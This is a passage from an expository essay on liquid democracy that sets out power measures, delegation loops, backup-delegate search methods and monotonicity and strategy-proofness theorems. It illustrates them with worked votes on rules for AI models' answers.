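Defenders of transitive proxy voting reply that a proxy who carries many votes can lose them at any time, because delegators can withdraw. In LiquidFeedback, delegators can vote directly without cancelling their delegation. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains that the program suspends a participant's delegation whenever they vote directly and restores it for later issues.

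One argument is that researchers have exaggerated the danger of long chains by treating delegations as fixed. Suppose each participant independently votes directly with probability *p*. A vote *d* steps away from a delegate reaches them only if its owner and everyone in between do not vote directly, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*d*. If the delegate votes, the expected number of votes they cast is 1, for their own vote, plus the sum of these probabilities over everyone whose chain leads to them.

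If people vote directly half the time (*p* = 50 per cent), a delegate at the end of a chain of 10,000 delegations can expect to cast about two votes, while one who receives 10,000 direct delegations can expect to cast 5,001. If people vote directly 1 per cent of the time, the figures are about 100 and 9,901.

For a graph without loops, this is the same sum as in viscous democracy, with α equal to 1 − *p*. But Boldi and colleagues reduce the weight of a vote after its owner has delegated it, whereas in LiquidFeedback every vote keeps its full weight and the sum only predicts how many votes will arrive.

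In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) propose this expected weight as a general measure of power. (Zhang and Grossi's earlier paper has the same main title.) They prove that it is the only measure that meets five conditions when each participant has at most one delegate. One condition is that a participant's power depends on who delegates to them, not on whom they delegate to. Another is that if someone switches between two delegates, neither of whom has delegated their own vote, the combined power of those two stays the same and nobody else's changes. The measure is also much easier to compute than Banzhaf-type indices, so a voting platform could display it during a vote.

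Expected weight is a better response to the worry about long chains than to the worry about popular delegates. Grossi and Nitsche accept that direct delegations are the more likely source of lasting power. They suggest that limits on passing votes along could backfire, because people would instead delegate directly to the most prominent person they expect to vote. That is plausible, but they offer no data on how people respond to such limits. Their calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to vote, but people who delegate probably do so because they seldom vote.

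Expected weight also measures votes, not influence over the result. Gita's weight is twice Kim's, yet they are equally likely to be decisive. A withdrawal can change weight and influence by different amounts. If the casting voter has five of the nine votes and loses one direct delegator, who then votes independently, the casting voter's weight falls by a fifth. They can no longer decide alone, but their Banzhaf index falls only from 100 to 94 per cent.

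The right to withdraw mainly protects people who have delegated. Sam never gave Ruth a vote, so he has none to take back. He can try to persuade Tess to vote for herself, if he can find out that she has delegated. Otherwise, the best answer to Sam is that votes are counted equally, and Ruth has two because two people wanted her to have them.

### Evidence from a party and from blockchain organisations

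The best-known early evidence comes from the German Pirate Party's use of LiquidFeedback, which raised concerns that power was concentrated in a few delegates. Zhang and Grossi cite a 2015 analysis of the party's data in which Kling and colleagues studied the power of final delegates using the Banzhaf index and argued that the problem may be limited in practice. Party members could expect to vote together repeatedly, so they had more opportunity to learn about their delegates than participants in a single consultation would have.

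*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) is a larger and more recent study. It covers 18 online organisations that run on the Ethereum blockchain, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Members hold digital tokens and either vote on proposals in proportion to their holdings or delegate that voting power. On average, holders had delegated 17 per cent of the voting tokens, and the delegations clustered on the most popular delegates.

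Some of the findings favour delegation. Holders of fewer tokens were more likely to delegate, and more active voters received more delegations, which suggests that people paid some attention to their delegates' records. Hall and Miyazaki also compared changes in voting between organisations that had set up an online hub for finding delegates and those that had not, and estimate that the hubs significantly increased both delegation and overall voting.

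But participation was low among delegates as well as other voters. A delegate who neither votes nor passes votes on wastes every vote they hold, including votes from people who might otherwise have voted themselves. This weakens the reply that delegators can always step in, because they would have to notice in time that their delegate wasn't going to vote.

The 17 per cent figure cannot be used as a forecast for a consultation on AI rules. It is a share of tokens, not of people, and the share of votes actually cast could be quite different. In these organisations, a member with a thousand tokens has a thousand times the voting power of a member with one, even before anyone delegates. In a consultation that gave each person one vote, any inequality in voting weight would come from delegation.

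## Loops, abstentions and backup delegates

Harding's version of May's theorem assumes that every vote reaches a casting voter. In practice, some do not. A delegation chain can end with someone who neither votes nor delegates, as happened in the blockchain organisations that Hall and Miyazaki studied, or it can run into a loop.

Suppose seven people vote on whether a developer must report a serious malfunction within three days. Anton and Bella vote yes, while Cyrus and Della vote no. Ewan names Farah, Farah names Gwen, and Gwen names Ewan. If the organiser drops the three votes in this loop, the vote is tied at two each, although the panel has an odd number of members. The result would be the same if Gwen handed in nothing, because Ewan's and Farah's votes would pass to her and not be cast.

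An organiser might adopt a fixed tie-break, such as letting "no" win because it keeps the present rules. This violates neutrality. If all four ballots in a two-two tie are reversed, the vote is still tied and "no" wins again, whereas neutrality requires "yes" to win.

Other tie-breaks also fail. Suppose the four ballots are reversed, and then Anton exchanges names with Cyrus, and Bella with Della. The submissions are then the same as at the start. Neutrality requires the result to reverse when the ballots do, and renaming anonymity requires it to stay the same when the names are exchanged, so only a tie satisfies both. A coin toss would favour nobody, but the submissions would no longer determine the result.

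If the organiser accepts ties, May's original theorem still applies to the final ballots, because it allows abstentions and each lost vote can count as an abstention. Harding's version is harder to apply because, once ties are possible, monotonicity is too weak to single out majority rule and positive responsiveness is too strong a condition on what participants submit.

### Dropped votes and monotonicity

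With two options and one delegate each, majority rule still meets both of Harding's monotonicity conditions when the organiser drops lost votes. The argument for the case where every vote arrives still works because the votes of a participant's group (the participant and everyone whose vote passes through them) follow the same route from the participant onwards, so they can disappear only together. If the participant votes yes instead of delegating, the whole group's votes become yeses, even if they had been lost. If the participant withdraws a no vote and delegates, the group's votes may disappear instead of moving to yes, but the no side gains no votes.

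Either way, yes keeps any lead it had. The same is true when someone who had neither voted nor delegated now delegates to a person whose vote already counts for yes, because the newcomer's group had contributed no votes and now all its votes go to yes.

A single decision can still have a large effect. Ewan's and Farah's votes follow Gwen's, so whichever side Gwen chooses wins by five to two.

### Three repairs

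The first solution is for voters to lodge a default vote in advance. If Ewan and Gwen have lodged yes and Farah has lodged no, yes wins by four to three. Every vote counts, the total is odd again, and Harding's theorem applies. But *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* describes backup votes as a "rather demanding assumption", which seems right, because many people delegate when they have no view on the question, and a default vote requires them to form one.

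LiquidFeedback uses default delegations, which apply only when a participant does not vote, so Ewan, Farah and Gwen can leave their loop in place permanently. If only Gwen votes on this question, and votes yes, the other two votes go to her as before. If Farah also votes, and votes no, Ewan's vote goes to Farah instead and no wins by four to three. The three votes are lost only if none of the three people votes.

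The third repair lets participants rank several delegates. If Gwen names Anton as a backup, the votes in the loop can pass to him, and yes wins by five to two. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2024), in *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy*, report that one or two backups per person almost eliminated stranded votes in many simulated networks.

| Repair | What each participant provides | When a vote still disappears |
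|---|---|---|
| Default vote | A complete ballot on every question | Never, if everyone lodges one |
| Default delegation | One standing delegate | When nobody along the chain votes |
| Backup delegates | A ranked list of delegates | When no route leads to a casting voter |

Backup delegates create a new problem because they can give a vote several routes to a casting voter. Suppose Gwen's backup is Anton and Ewan's is Cyrus. The organiser could use a depth-first search, which follows first choices until it reaches a dead end, then steps back and tries the previous person's next choice. No route may visit the same person twice. Ewan's vote goes to Farah and then Gwen, cannot return to Ewan, and so goes to Anton. Farah's vote goes through Gwen and Ewan to Cyrus. Gwen's vote goes through Ewan to Farah, who has no backup, so it steps back to Ewan and goes to Cyrus. The result is a four-to-three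 win for No.

A breadth-first search takes the shortest route to a casting voter and uses the rankings only to choose between routes of equal length. Ewan's vote goes straight to Cyrus, Gwen's goes straight to Anton, and Farah's reaches Anton through Gwen. This time yes wins four to three. The participants' submissions are the same in both cases, so the organiser's choice of search decides the result.

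### When receiving a vote does harm

Depth-first search has a worse defect, which Kotsialou and Riley (2020) demonstrate with five voters in *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*. In their example, with names added here, Rita votes yes and Sven votes no. Paul's first choice is Quinn, with Rita as backup. Quinn's first choice is Theo, with Sven as backup. Paul's vote goes to Quinn. At first Theo abstains, so both votes go to Sven, and no wins by three to one.

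Theo then decides to delegate, with Paul as first choice and Rita as backup. This completes a loop of first choices from Paul to Quinn to Theo and back to Paul, and each vote leaves it at a different point:

- Paul's vote goes to Quinn and Theo, cannot return to Paul, and so goes to Theo's backup, Rita.
- Quinn's vote goes to Theo and Paul, cannot return to Quinn, and so goes to Paul's backup, who is also Rita.
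- Theo's vote goes to Paul and Quinn, cannot return to Theo, and so goes to Quinn's backup, Sven.

Yes now wins by three to two. Gaining Theo's vote made Sven lose, because Theo's delegation also diverted Paul's and Quinn's votes to Rita. This could not have happened if each voter had named only one delegate.

| | Depth-first, yes to no | Breadth-first, yes to no |
|---|---|---|
| Theo abstains | 1–3 | 2–2 |
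| Theo delegates | 3–2 | 3–2 |

Kotsialou and Riley's remedy is breadth-first search. Paul's vote goes directly to Rita and Quinn's directly to Sven, whatever Theo does. When Theo delegates, Theo's shortest route leads to Rita, who gains one vote and wins. Kotsialou and Riley prove that under this search, with two options and majority rule, no casting voter is worse off for receiving a vote. This holds because anyone whose shortest route passes through Theo must end up with Theo's final delegate, so only one casting voter can gain votes when Theo joins. They also prove that depth-first search is safe if the graph of all delegations, including backups, contains no loop. An organiser cannot count on that, since getting votes out of loops is one of the main reasons for having backups.

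Breadth-first search also has a drawback, because a voter can gain a vote for her side by copying her delegate's ballot instead of delegating. Suppose Hana delegates to Igor, who votes yes. Jade's first choice is Hana and her backup is Karl, who votes no. Karl is one step away from Jade and Igor is two, so Jade's vote goes to Karl and the result is a tie at two each. If Hana instead finds out how Igor is voting and submits the same ballot herself, Jade's vote goes to Hana, who is now a casting voter one step away. Yes then wins by three to one, although neither Hana nor Igor has changed their opinion. Under depth-first search, yes would have won by three to one in both cases.

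### Seven properties that no system can have

Some such compromise is unavoidable. Behrens and Swierczek (2015), in *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight*, consider every system in which people may freely vote, abstain or delegate to one or more people in order of preference. They list seven properties that they expect of such a system:

1. Precedence: if none of a participant's delegates delegates further, the participant's vote follows the first choice, or the second if the first abstains.
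2. Anonymity: participants who behave in the same way are interchangeable. This is renaming anonymity.
3. Neutrality: exchanging yes and no on every ballot exchanges their totals.
4. Consistency: separate pieces of the delegation graph do not affect each other.
5. Directionality: a person's delegation may affect how their own vote is used, but not how their delegate's vote is used, unless a loop leads back to them.
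6. Equality of direct and delegating voters: copying a delegate's vote by hand gives the same totals as delegating, provided that the delegates do not delegate further.
7. No negative voting weight: if someone's delegated vote counts for the winning side, an abstainer who starts delegating to that person cannot make that side lose.

Each property seems reasonable, but Behrens and Swierczek use a 26-case proof to show that no system has all seven. The early cases use short chains to work out where votes must go. In one, A prefers B to C, B has delegated to D, and D votes yes. By directionality, A cannot affect B's vote, so B's vote follows D's. If B had copied D's yes by hand, precedence would have given A's vote to yes as well. By equality, the totals are the same whether B copies D's vote or delegates to D, so A's vote must also count for yes when B delegates. They repeat such steps to extend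 the result to longer and longer chains.

The last two cases produce the contradiction. There are thirteen voters, A to M. Four of them have backups, all of whom vote directly.

| Voter | First choice | Backup | Backup's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | yes |
| D | E | F | no |
| G | H | I | no |
| J | K | L | yes |

B delegates to D, E to G and H to J, without backups. M has no connection to the others. K abstains at first. The first choices then form a single chain from A to K, and by the earlier cases everyone on it except K must vote yes, as L does. These seven votes, with C's and L's, give yes nine votes. F, I and M vote no, so yes wins by nine to three.

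Now K delegates to A, whose vote was counting for yes. By the seventh property, yes must still win. But the chain has become a loop of eight people, with four ways out through backup delegates. Starting from A and going round, the backups vote yes, no, no, yes. Reversing every ballot in this piece of the graph gives no, yes, yes, no, which is the same pattern starting from G instead of A. The reversed piece is therefore the original with its members renamed.

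Neutrality implies that the reversal swaps the piece's totals for yes and no, while anonymity implies that the totals stay the same. The two totals must therefore be equal, however the system handles loops, so M's separate vote decides the result in favour of no. K has turned a win for yes into a defeat by delegating to someone on the yes side, which contradicts the seventh property.

Depth-first search produces this reversal. Yes wins by nine to three while K abstains, but no wins by seven to six once K delegates. Breadth-first search avoids the reversal because no already leads by seven to five while K abstains, and K's delegation only narrows the lead to seven to six. However, breadth-first search violates the sixth property, as Hana's example shows. Behrens and Swierczek consider that property important because people with better contacts or technical skills would find copying easier.

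### Choosing among routes

*Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* examines a broad class of methods that choose each vote's route using only the ranks of the delegations along it. It focuses on two conditions, confluence and copy-robustness. Confluence requires a vote that reaches another delegator to continue along the same route as that delegator's own vote. Copy-robustness is close to the sixth property above. If someone with a direct link to their final delegate votes in person instead, the two must carry the same combined weight as before.

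Every confluent method in this class protects casting voters from Sven's misfortune, but none is both confluent and copy-robust. Further theorems pin down the two searches:

- Depth-first search is the only copy-robust method in the class that, when two routes differ only in the rank of the last step, takes the better-ranked one.
- Breadth-first search is the only confluent method in the class that, between any two routes of equal length, takes the one with the better rank at the first point where they differ.

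The second theorem gives only weak support for breadth-first search, because the paper describes the condition on routes of equal length as technical, with no appeal as a principle of fairness. MinSum, a confluent alternative, adds up the ranks along each route and chooses the route with the lowest total. In simulations with 1,000 people, routes averaged 5.0 steps under depth-first search, 1.4 under breadth-first search and 1.9 under MinSum. The lowest-ranked delegate used was on average someone's tenth choice under breadth-first search, compared with about their fifth under MinSum and third under depth-first search. MinSum seems the most sensible of the three for an organiser who wants backups.

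Methods outside the class can be both confluent and copy-robust. One of them, Borda branching, chooses all delegations at once to minimise the sum of their ranks. But it sometimes has to break ties by name, using an arbitrary order of priority. Suppose Xenia and Yusuf are each other's first choice, with Zara as Xenia's backup and Axel as Yusuf's. Sending both votes to Zara or both to Axel uses one first choice and one second choice, so the two options tie.

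Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin prove that this difficulty is general. If each vote must go to a single final delegate, no method can combine confluence, copy-robustness and renaming anonymity. Xenia and Yusuf are in symmetrical positions, so by anonymity either each vote goes to its owner's backup or each goes to the other person's backup. Confluence rules out the second, because if Xenia's vote reached Axel through Yusuf, Yusuf's own vote would have to go to Axel too. So Xenia's vote goes to Zara and Yusuf's goes to Axel.

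Suppose Yusuf now votes in person, copying Axel. By copy-robustness, Yusuf and Axel must still have two votes between them. Xenia's vote therefore stays with Zara, which already looks wrong because Xenia's first choice is now voting. The contradiction comes from reaching the same submissions from a different starting point, where the same reasoning gives Xenia's vote to Yusuf.

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin solve this by splitting votes. A random walk starts with a delegator and moves from person to person, nearly always to the first choice and very rarely to a backup, until it reaches a casting voter. Each casting voter receives a share of the delegator's vote equal to the probability that the walk ends with them, as the chance of taking a backup shrinks towards zero. This rule divides Xenia's and Yusuf's votes equally between Zara and Axel. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin show that the random walk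 rule gives the same shares as averaging over all the equally good Borda branchings, and that it meets generalised versions of all three conditions.

The generalised conditions guarantee less than the originals. In Kotsialou and Riley's example, "no" also wins by three to one under the random walk rule while Theo abstains. Once Theo delegates, the walk is equally likely to leave the loop at Paul, Quinn or Theo, and two of these exits lead to Rita. Each of the three votes is therefore split, with two thirds going to Rita and one third to Sven, and "yes" wins by three to two. Theo's delegation gives Sven part of Theo's vote but makes Sven's side lose. Harding's theorem also doesn't apply to this system, because the rule splits votes.

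### Loops on purpose

LiquidFeedback's developers think researchers worry too much about loops. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that like-minded people who trust one another may deliberately form loops of default delegations. Whoever finds time to vote on a question then votes on behalf of all of them, and their votes are lost only if none of them votes.

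The arithmetic supports this. Suppose each of seven people votes on 30 per cent of questions, independently of the others.

| Default delegations | Expected votes lost out of seven |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 |
| One chain, whose last member names nobody | 2.1 |
| One loop through all seven | 0.6 |

The loop fails only when all seven abstain, which happens on about 8 per cent of questions. Brill and colleagues observe that a single loop through everyone always minimises the expected number of lost votes. This doesn't make it a good arrangement, because people on opposite sides would cast each other's votes.

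Their model, presented in July 2026, therefore accounts for what people want from a delegate. Each voter has a position on a line from 0 to 1, a fixed probability of voting, and a tolerance, the greatest distance at which they would accept a final delegate. A voter's benefit from being represented is their tolerance minus the distance to the final delegate, or zero if their vote disappears. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can raise their expected benefit by changing only their own default delegate.

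Suppose that acceptance is always mutual and that nobody is certain to vote or certain to abstain. Then in any equilibrium, every connected group of two or more people contains exactly one loop. In a group without a loop, the chains must end with somebody who names no delegate, say Maya, and somebody else, say Noah, must name her. Noah finds Maya acceptable, so she also finds him acceptable. If she named him, she would be represented on questions where he votes and she does not, and she would lose nothing on other questions. She therefore has a reason to name him, which would create a loop. If they are 0.1 apart, and each has a tolerance of 0.25 and a 30 per cent chance of voting, her expected gain is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.03. A group cannot contain a second loop because each person has only one default delegate.

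To find out whether equilibria usually exist, Brill and colleagues simulated 20,000 groups of up to 100 voters. They started from random delegations and let voters switch one at a time to their best available delegate. The switching stopped in all 20,000 groups, so each had an equilibrium. But every voter in a group had the same tolerance, which makes acceptance mutual. The researchers also found a group of only three voters, with unequal tolerances, that has no equilibrium.

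They also found a counterexample with equal tolerances. Four voters stand at 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, with a tolerance of 0.2, and the one at 0.3 always votes. At every step below, the voter at 0 does best by naming the voter at 0.05. The two in the middle, here called Lev (at 0.05) and Mina (at 0.15), keep reacting to each other:

1. Lev names the voter at 0, and Mina does best by naming Lev.
2. Lev then prefers to name Mina, who is more likely to vote than the voter at 0.
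3. Mina's delegation to Lev now leads only back to herself if he does not vote, so she switches to the voter at 0.3.
4. Lev's vote can now end up at 0.3, which is beyond his tolerance, so he returns to the voter at 0 and the sequence starts again.

The differences in benefit are tiny (at one point Mina compares 0.0652 with 0.0650), which may be why no such case turned up among the random groups. An equilibrium always exists if delegates may not pass votes on, so the instability comes from transitivity.

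When the simulations reached an equilibrium, voters were well represented. In further tests with unequal tolerances, their total benefit averaged at least 97 per cent of an upper bound on what any set of delegations could achieve, compared with about half of that bound when nobody delegated. Nearly all connected groups contained a loop, with about five members on average.

These results make a good case for default delegations on a platform that puts many questions to the same people, but a weaker one for a single vote. The voters in the model care about who represents them, not about which option wins, and they decide independently whether to take part. But friends who form a loop may well overlook the same consultation, and then none of their votes would count.

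## Three options: when added support makes an option lose

With three options, participants can have partial views, which a yes-or-no question rules out. Ranking R, C and F (refusing, answering with cautions and answering in full) involves three comparisons, and a participant may have settled only some of them. There are 19 consistent submissions: six complete rankings, one blank, and twelve that record only one or two views. The voting rule needs complete rankings, so participants who submit one of those twelve need a delegate, who might contradict the views they already have. Their choice of delegate can therefore depend on those views. If changing one view leads them to change delegates, their vote is counted according to a different ballot, which may differ from the old one on all three comparisons.

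### Who may delegate to whom

The agreement rule requires a delegate to share all of a participant's settled views. If a participant has settled only that C is better than F, a delegate can have any of three of the six complete rankings. If the participant also thinks R is better than F, only two of those rankings qualify (R, C, F and C, R, F). The delegate may also have an incomplete ranking and pass the vote on. If nobody qualifies, the participant's default vote counts.

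Harding proves that only the agreement rule meets four conditions:

- Proxy availability: whatever views a participant holds, there is some combination of other people's views that would give them a permitted delegate.
- Independence of irrelevant proxies: whether one person may delegate to another depends only on the views of those two.
- Zero regret: whoever finally casts a vote shares every settled view of the vote's owner.
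- Preference monotonicity: if a participant may delegate to one person, they may also delegate to anyone who shares at least the same views with them and contradicts no more of them.

The agreement rule guarantees zero regret even on long chains, because each delegate holds all the views of the person before. The argument that no other rule works starts with someone who shares all of a participant's views. By availability, the participant could delegate to somebody in at least one situation. By independence, that permission still holds if everyone else's views change. Nobody can agree with the participant more than a person who shares every view, so preference monotonicity requires the rule to permit delegation to that person too.

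A different rule would therefore have to let a participant delegate to someone who lacks one of the participant's views. Suppose Emil ranks F last, and the rule lets him delegate to Lotte, who prefers R to F but has no view on whether C is better than F. Lotte may delegate to a voter who ranks R first, F second and C last, since that voter shares her only view. Emil's vote would then count for F over C, which violates zero regret.

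Zero regret is the most debatable of the four. In the 2019 thesis, Harding considers it desirable for an individual voter but implausible as a description of all real delegations. A participant might not mind a final delegate who contradicts a minor view, as long as the delegate agrees with them on the comparison they care about most. Harding mainly treats rules like the agreement rule as descriptions of how people choose delegates, and suggests that imposing one would make more sense if voters were software agents whose behaviour had to be predictable.

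### An example with fourteen people

With three options, Harding's two monotonicity conditions concern single comparisons. Addition monotonicity means that a winning option still wins if a participant adds a comparison in its favour. Deletion monotonicity means that it still wins if a participant drops a comparison against it. Both conditions assume that the participant's ranking of possible delegates stays the same.

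Harding's impossibility theorem is about scoring rules, which give an option points for its place on each ballot. A lower place never earns more points than a higher one, and first place earns more than last. Examples with three options are counting first choices, which gives 1, 0 and 0 points, and the Borda count, which gives 2, 1 and 0. The theorem is that, with three options and at least 14 participants, no scoring rule meets both monotonicity conditions if the choice of delegates satisfies independence and preference monotonicity.

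For 14 people, Harding's proof uses the following ballots. Thirteen people vote directly, and ties go to C.

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| C, R, F | 5 |
| R, C, F | 5, including Rosa |
| F, R, C | 2 |
| F, C, R | 1, Felix |

The fourteenth, Alma, has no views. She trusts Felix most and Rosa second, so she delegates to Felix. C and R then have five first choices each and F has four, and C wins on the tie-break.

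Alma now decides that answering with cautions is better than answering in full, and adds C over F to her submission. Felix ranks F above C, so under the agreement rule he can no longer be her proxy. Her vote goes to Rosa, who agrees with her about C and F but ranks R first. R wins with six first choices to C's five and F's three, so Alma's new preference for C over F has made C lose.

| Ballot cast for Alma | First choices (C–R–F) | Borda points (C–R–F) | Winner |
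|---|---|---|---|
| Felix's: F, C, R | 5–5–4 | 17–17–8 | C, on the tie-break |
| Rosa's: R, C, F | 5–6–3 | 17–19–6 | R |
| For comparison: C, F, R | 6–5–3 | 18–17–7 | C |

C is second on both Felix's ballot and Rosa's, so the move gives C no extra points under any scoring rule, while R goes from last place to first.

The last row shows what would have happened without delegation. If Alma had voted F, C, R herself and then moved C above F, C would have won outright. Scoring rules are always monotonic when everyone votes directly, because an option that moves up a place cannot lose points and the option it passes cannot gain any. Some other rules fail even then. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) lists Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the lowest Borda score, as one of them. With a scoring rule, the failure must come from delegation. It doesn't need a loop, unlike the failure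 in the yes-or-no example with backup delegates.

### How far the example extends

The example also works without a tie. Suppose three people with no views have delegated to Alma, so she carries four votes, and the other voters' first choices are eight for C, five for R and two for F. While Alma delegates to Felix, C leads F by eight to six and R by eight to five. When her one new opinion leads her to delegate to Rosa instead, R overcomes C's three-vote lead and wins by nine to eight.

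The problem can also arise with fewer than 14 participants. Harding uses 14 so that much the same ballots work for every scoring rule. If the organiser counts only first choices and breaks ties in favour of C, six people are enough. Two put C first, two (including Rosa) put R first, Felix puts F first, and Alma again starts with Felix as proxy. Each option then has two votes, so C wins the tie. When Alma switches to Rosa, R wins with three votes to C's two and F's one.

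Single-peaked preferences don't prevent it either. In the example with 14 people, only the two voters who rank F, R, C lack single-peaked preferences on the line from R to F. If they ranked F, C, R instead, the first choices would stay the same, and so would both results.

Comparing the options two at a time gives the same reversal. While Alma delegates to Felix, C and R tie at seven votes each, and both beat F. When she delegates to Rosa instead, R beats C by eight votes to six and beats F by eleven to three.

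Harding's thesis contains a broader version of the theorem that covers every anonymous and neutral rule that picks a single winner, provided the number of participants is odd and large enough. But its proof relies on an unproved claim that F cannot win from such a weak position. The later paper proves this claim for scoring rules by adding up the points, so its narrower theorem is safer to rely on. The thesis also extends the argument to larger menus by adding an option that everyone ranks last.

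### Why the proof covers free choice

The proof must cover every method of choosing delegates that satisfies the two conditions, not just the agreement rule. Harding divides these methods into three cases. In each case, Alma's vote moves from a ballot of F, C, R to one of R, C, F.

1. A single settled view can limit the choice of delegates. Alma starts with no views and adds C over F, as in the example.
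2. A single view never limits the choice, but two views that put the same option last can. Alma starts with R over F and delegates to Felix. When she adds C over F, she has to leave him for Rosa.
3. Neither limits the choice, so someone who has settled only which option is worst may delegate to anyone. Alma starts by voting F, C, R herself. She then drops her view that F is better than C and delegates to the person she trusts most, who in this case is Rosa.

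Preference monotonicity excludes Felix in the first two cases. His ballot contradicts Alma's views as much as possible, so if she could delegate to him, she could delegate to anybody. Independence lets Harding choose the other voters' ballots freely, because their views cannot affect whether Alma may delegate to Felix or Rosa.

In the third case, participants choose their delegates freely. C loses because Alma has dropped a view against it, so deletion monotonicity fails. But Alma's choice of delegate is strange, because she still thinks R is the worst option and her delegate puts it first. People may occasionally do this, perhaps because they trust the delegate's judgement more than their own, but this case is a much weaker objection to free choice than the first example is to the agreement rule.

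The first example can still arise when voters choose their proxies freely. Alma may choose to leave Felix once she disagrees with him, as Harding expects voters to do. If she then picks Rosa, R wins, just as it did under the agreement rule.

### Would another rule help?

Both conditions on the choice of delegates are hard to object to. Without independence, Alma could lose the right to delegate to Felix because a third person changed their mind. Without preference monotonicity, a rule could let her delegate to one person and stop her from delegating to another who agrees with her more.

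Requiring less agreement would not necessarily help. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (2023) covers yes-or-no issues, and its voters accept a proxy who agrees with them on enough of these, such as two out of three. An organiser could adapt this to rankings by requiring a delegate to share at least half of a participant's settled views. This rule satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies. The example doesn't change, because Alma has only one view and Felix contradicts it.

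The failure can also occur under rules that violate one of the conditions. Suppose participants may delegate only to people they know, and only if those people share their views. This rule violates preference monotonicity, because it excludes strangers who agree with a participant just as much. But if Alma knows both Felix and Rosa, the result is the same as before.

The organiser could instead let Alma keep Felix after she has changed her mind. C would still win on the tie-break, but her vote would count for F over C, against the only view she holds. Keeping a delegate also works only while a participant's ranking is incomplete. Suppose Alma ranks R first, has no view on C and F, and has kept a delegate who votes C, R, F. C wins with six first choices to R's five. If she then decides that C is better than F, her ranking is complete, and in Harding's model she has to vote directly. She votes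 R, C, F, and R wins by six to five. Her added support for C has again made C lose, because she had kept a delegate who disagreed with her about the best option.

A more promising solution is to let participants keep their own comparisons and delegate only the rest. Alma would contribute C over F, and Felix would contribute C over R and F over R. Together these make the ranking C, F, R, and C wins outright. As long as the combined comparisons form a ranking, adding C over F can only move C up one place, past F, so a scoring rule stays monotonic. But if Alma delegated to one of the voters who rank F, R, C, her ballot would contain a cycle, with C over F, F over R and R over C, and the organiser would need another rule to resolve it. Grossi and colleagues list this kind of partial delegation among the topics that need more research.

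How much the failure matters depends partly on who is complaining. Alma has no view on C and R, so the change from C to R doesn't go against anything she has said. Under the agreement rule, whoever casts her vote must rank C above F, so her new view cannot give F another first choice. C's supporters have a stronger complaint, because they persuaded Alma that C was better than F, and C would have won if they hadn't. If Alma had wanted C to win, she would have done better to leave her view off the ballot, so the rule can also reward deliberate misreporting.

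The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Grossi and colleagues report that research on transitive proxy voting severely lacks data on real delegations. To estimate how often added support makes an option lose, researchers would need to know who had delegated to whom, which views participants had settled, and whom they would choose if they left their current delegate.

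## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with delegation

Alma could have helped C by leaving one of her sincere views off her ballot. People who vote directly face similar temptations, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no acceptable rule removes them all. Suppose a rule takes each participant's complete ranking of three or more options and always picks a single winner, and that each option wins for some combination of ballots. If the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no participant ever gains by submitting an insincere ballot, then it is a dictatorship, in which the same participant's first choice always wins.

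A three-voter example from Grossi's lecture notes shows how a voter can gain by voting insincerely. In a version adapted to the medicine question, the options are to refuse (R), answer with cautions (C) or answer in full (F). Greta ranks them R, C, F; Nils ranks them C, R, F; and Olga ranks them F, C, R. The organiser counts first choices and breaks ties in favour of R. Each option has one first choice, so R wins, which is Olga's worst result. If she puts C first instead, C wins by two votes to one.

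Other rules have the same weakness. The French Academy of Sciences tried the Borda count and, as Grossi reports, dropped it because members could manipulate it. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

### How one person ends up in control

Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, proves the theorem using decisive groups. A group is decisive if an option wins whenever all the group's members put it first. The participants as a whole are decisive, and Ninjbat shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves one decisive person, who is the dictator.

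A full proof along these lines is short when there are only two participants, Otto and Petra, and three options. It assumes that the rule is strategy-proof and that every option can win.

1. If both put the same option first, it wins. Take a pair of ballots for which R wins, and let Otto switch to a ballot with R first. R must still win, because otherwise someone who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. The same is true when Petra switches.
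2. Let Otto rank R, F, C and Petra rank F, R, C. C cannot win, because Otto could then put F first and get F, which he prefers. So either R or F wins. Suppose R does.
3. Petra now moves R to last place and submits F, C, R. F cannot win, or she would have gained by submitting this ballot when her sincere ranking was F, R, C. C cannot win either, because Otto ranks it last and could still get F. So R wins even though Petra ranks it last. No other ballot from Petra can change the result, since any change would be a gain for her. Otto can also reorder C and F without losing R, because he could always go back to his old ballot. So R wins whenever Otto puts it first.
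4. If F had won in step 2, the same reasoning would show that F wins whenever Petra puts it first. This works for any two options *x* and *y*: either Otto can secure *x* by putting it first, or Petra can secure *y*. Since Otto can secure R, Petra cannot secure C or F, because Otto might put R first at the same time. Applying the argument to F and C, and then to C and F, shows that Otto can secure those two options as well.

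The proof assumes that people can hold any ranking, including one that puts C last, so it can fail if preferences are single-peaked.

### Why delegation does not remove the problem

The theorem still holds for proxy votes because, as Harding notes, they include ordinary votes as a special case. So if a proxy vote is strategy-proof, the rule *f* that the organiser applies to the final ballots must be too. Any option that can win the proxy vote can also win under *f*, so if three or more options can win, *f* must be a dictatorship.

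This argument uses only votes in which nobody delegates. Gibbard's 1973 paper, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes: A General Result*, rules out the possibility that delegation would give people like Olga a new choice that always served them at least as well as any trick. Its theorem covers any procedure in which each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the result, without chance. Actions include submitting a ranking, naming a delegate, listing backups and lodging a default vote. If at least three results are possible and nobody is a dictator, then some participant, with some ranking of the results, has no action that is best whatever the others do.

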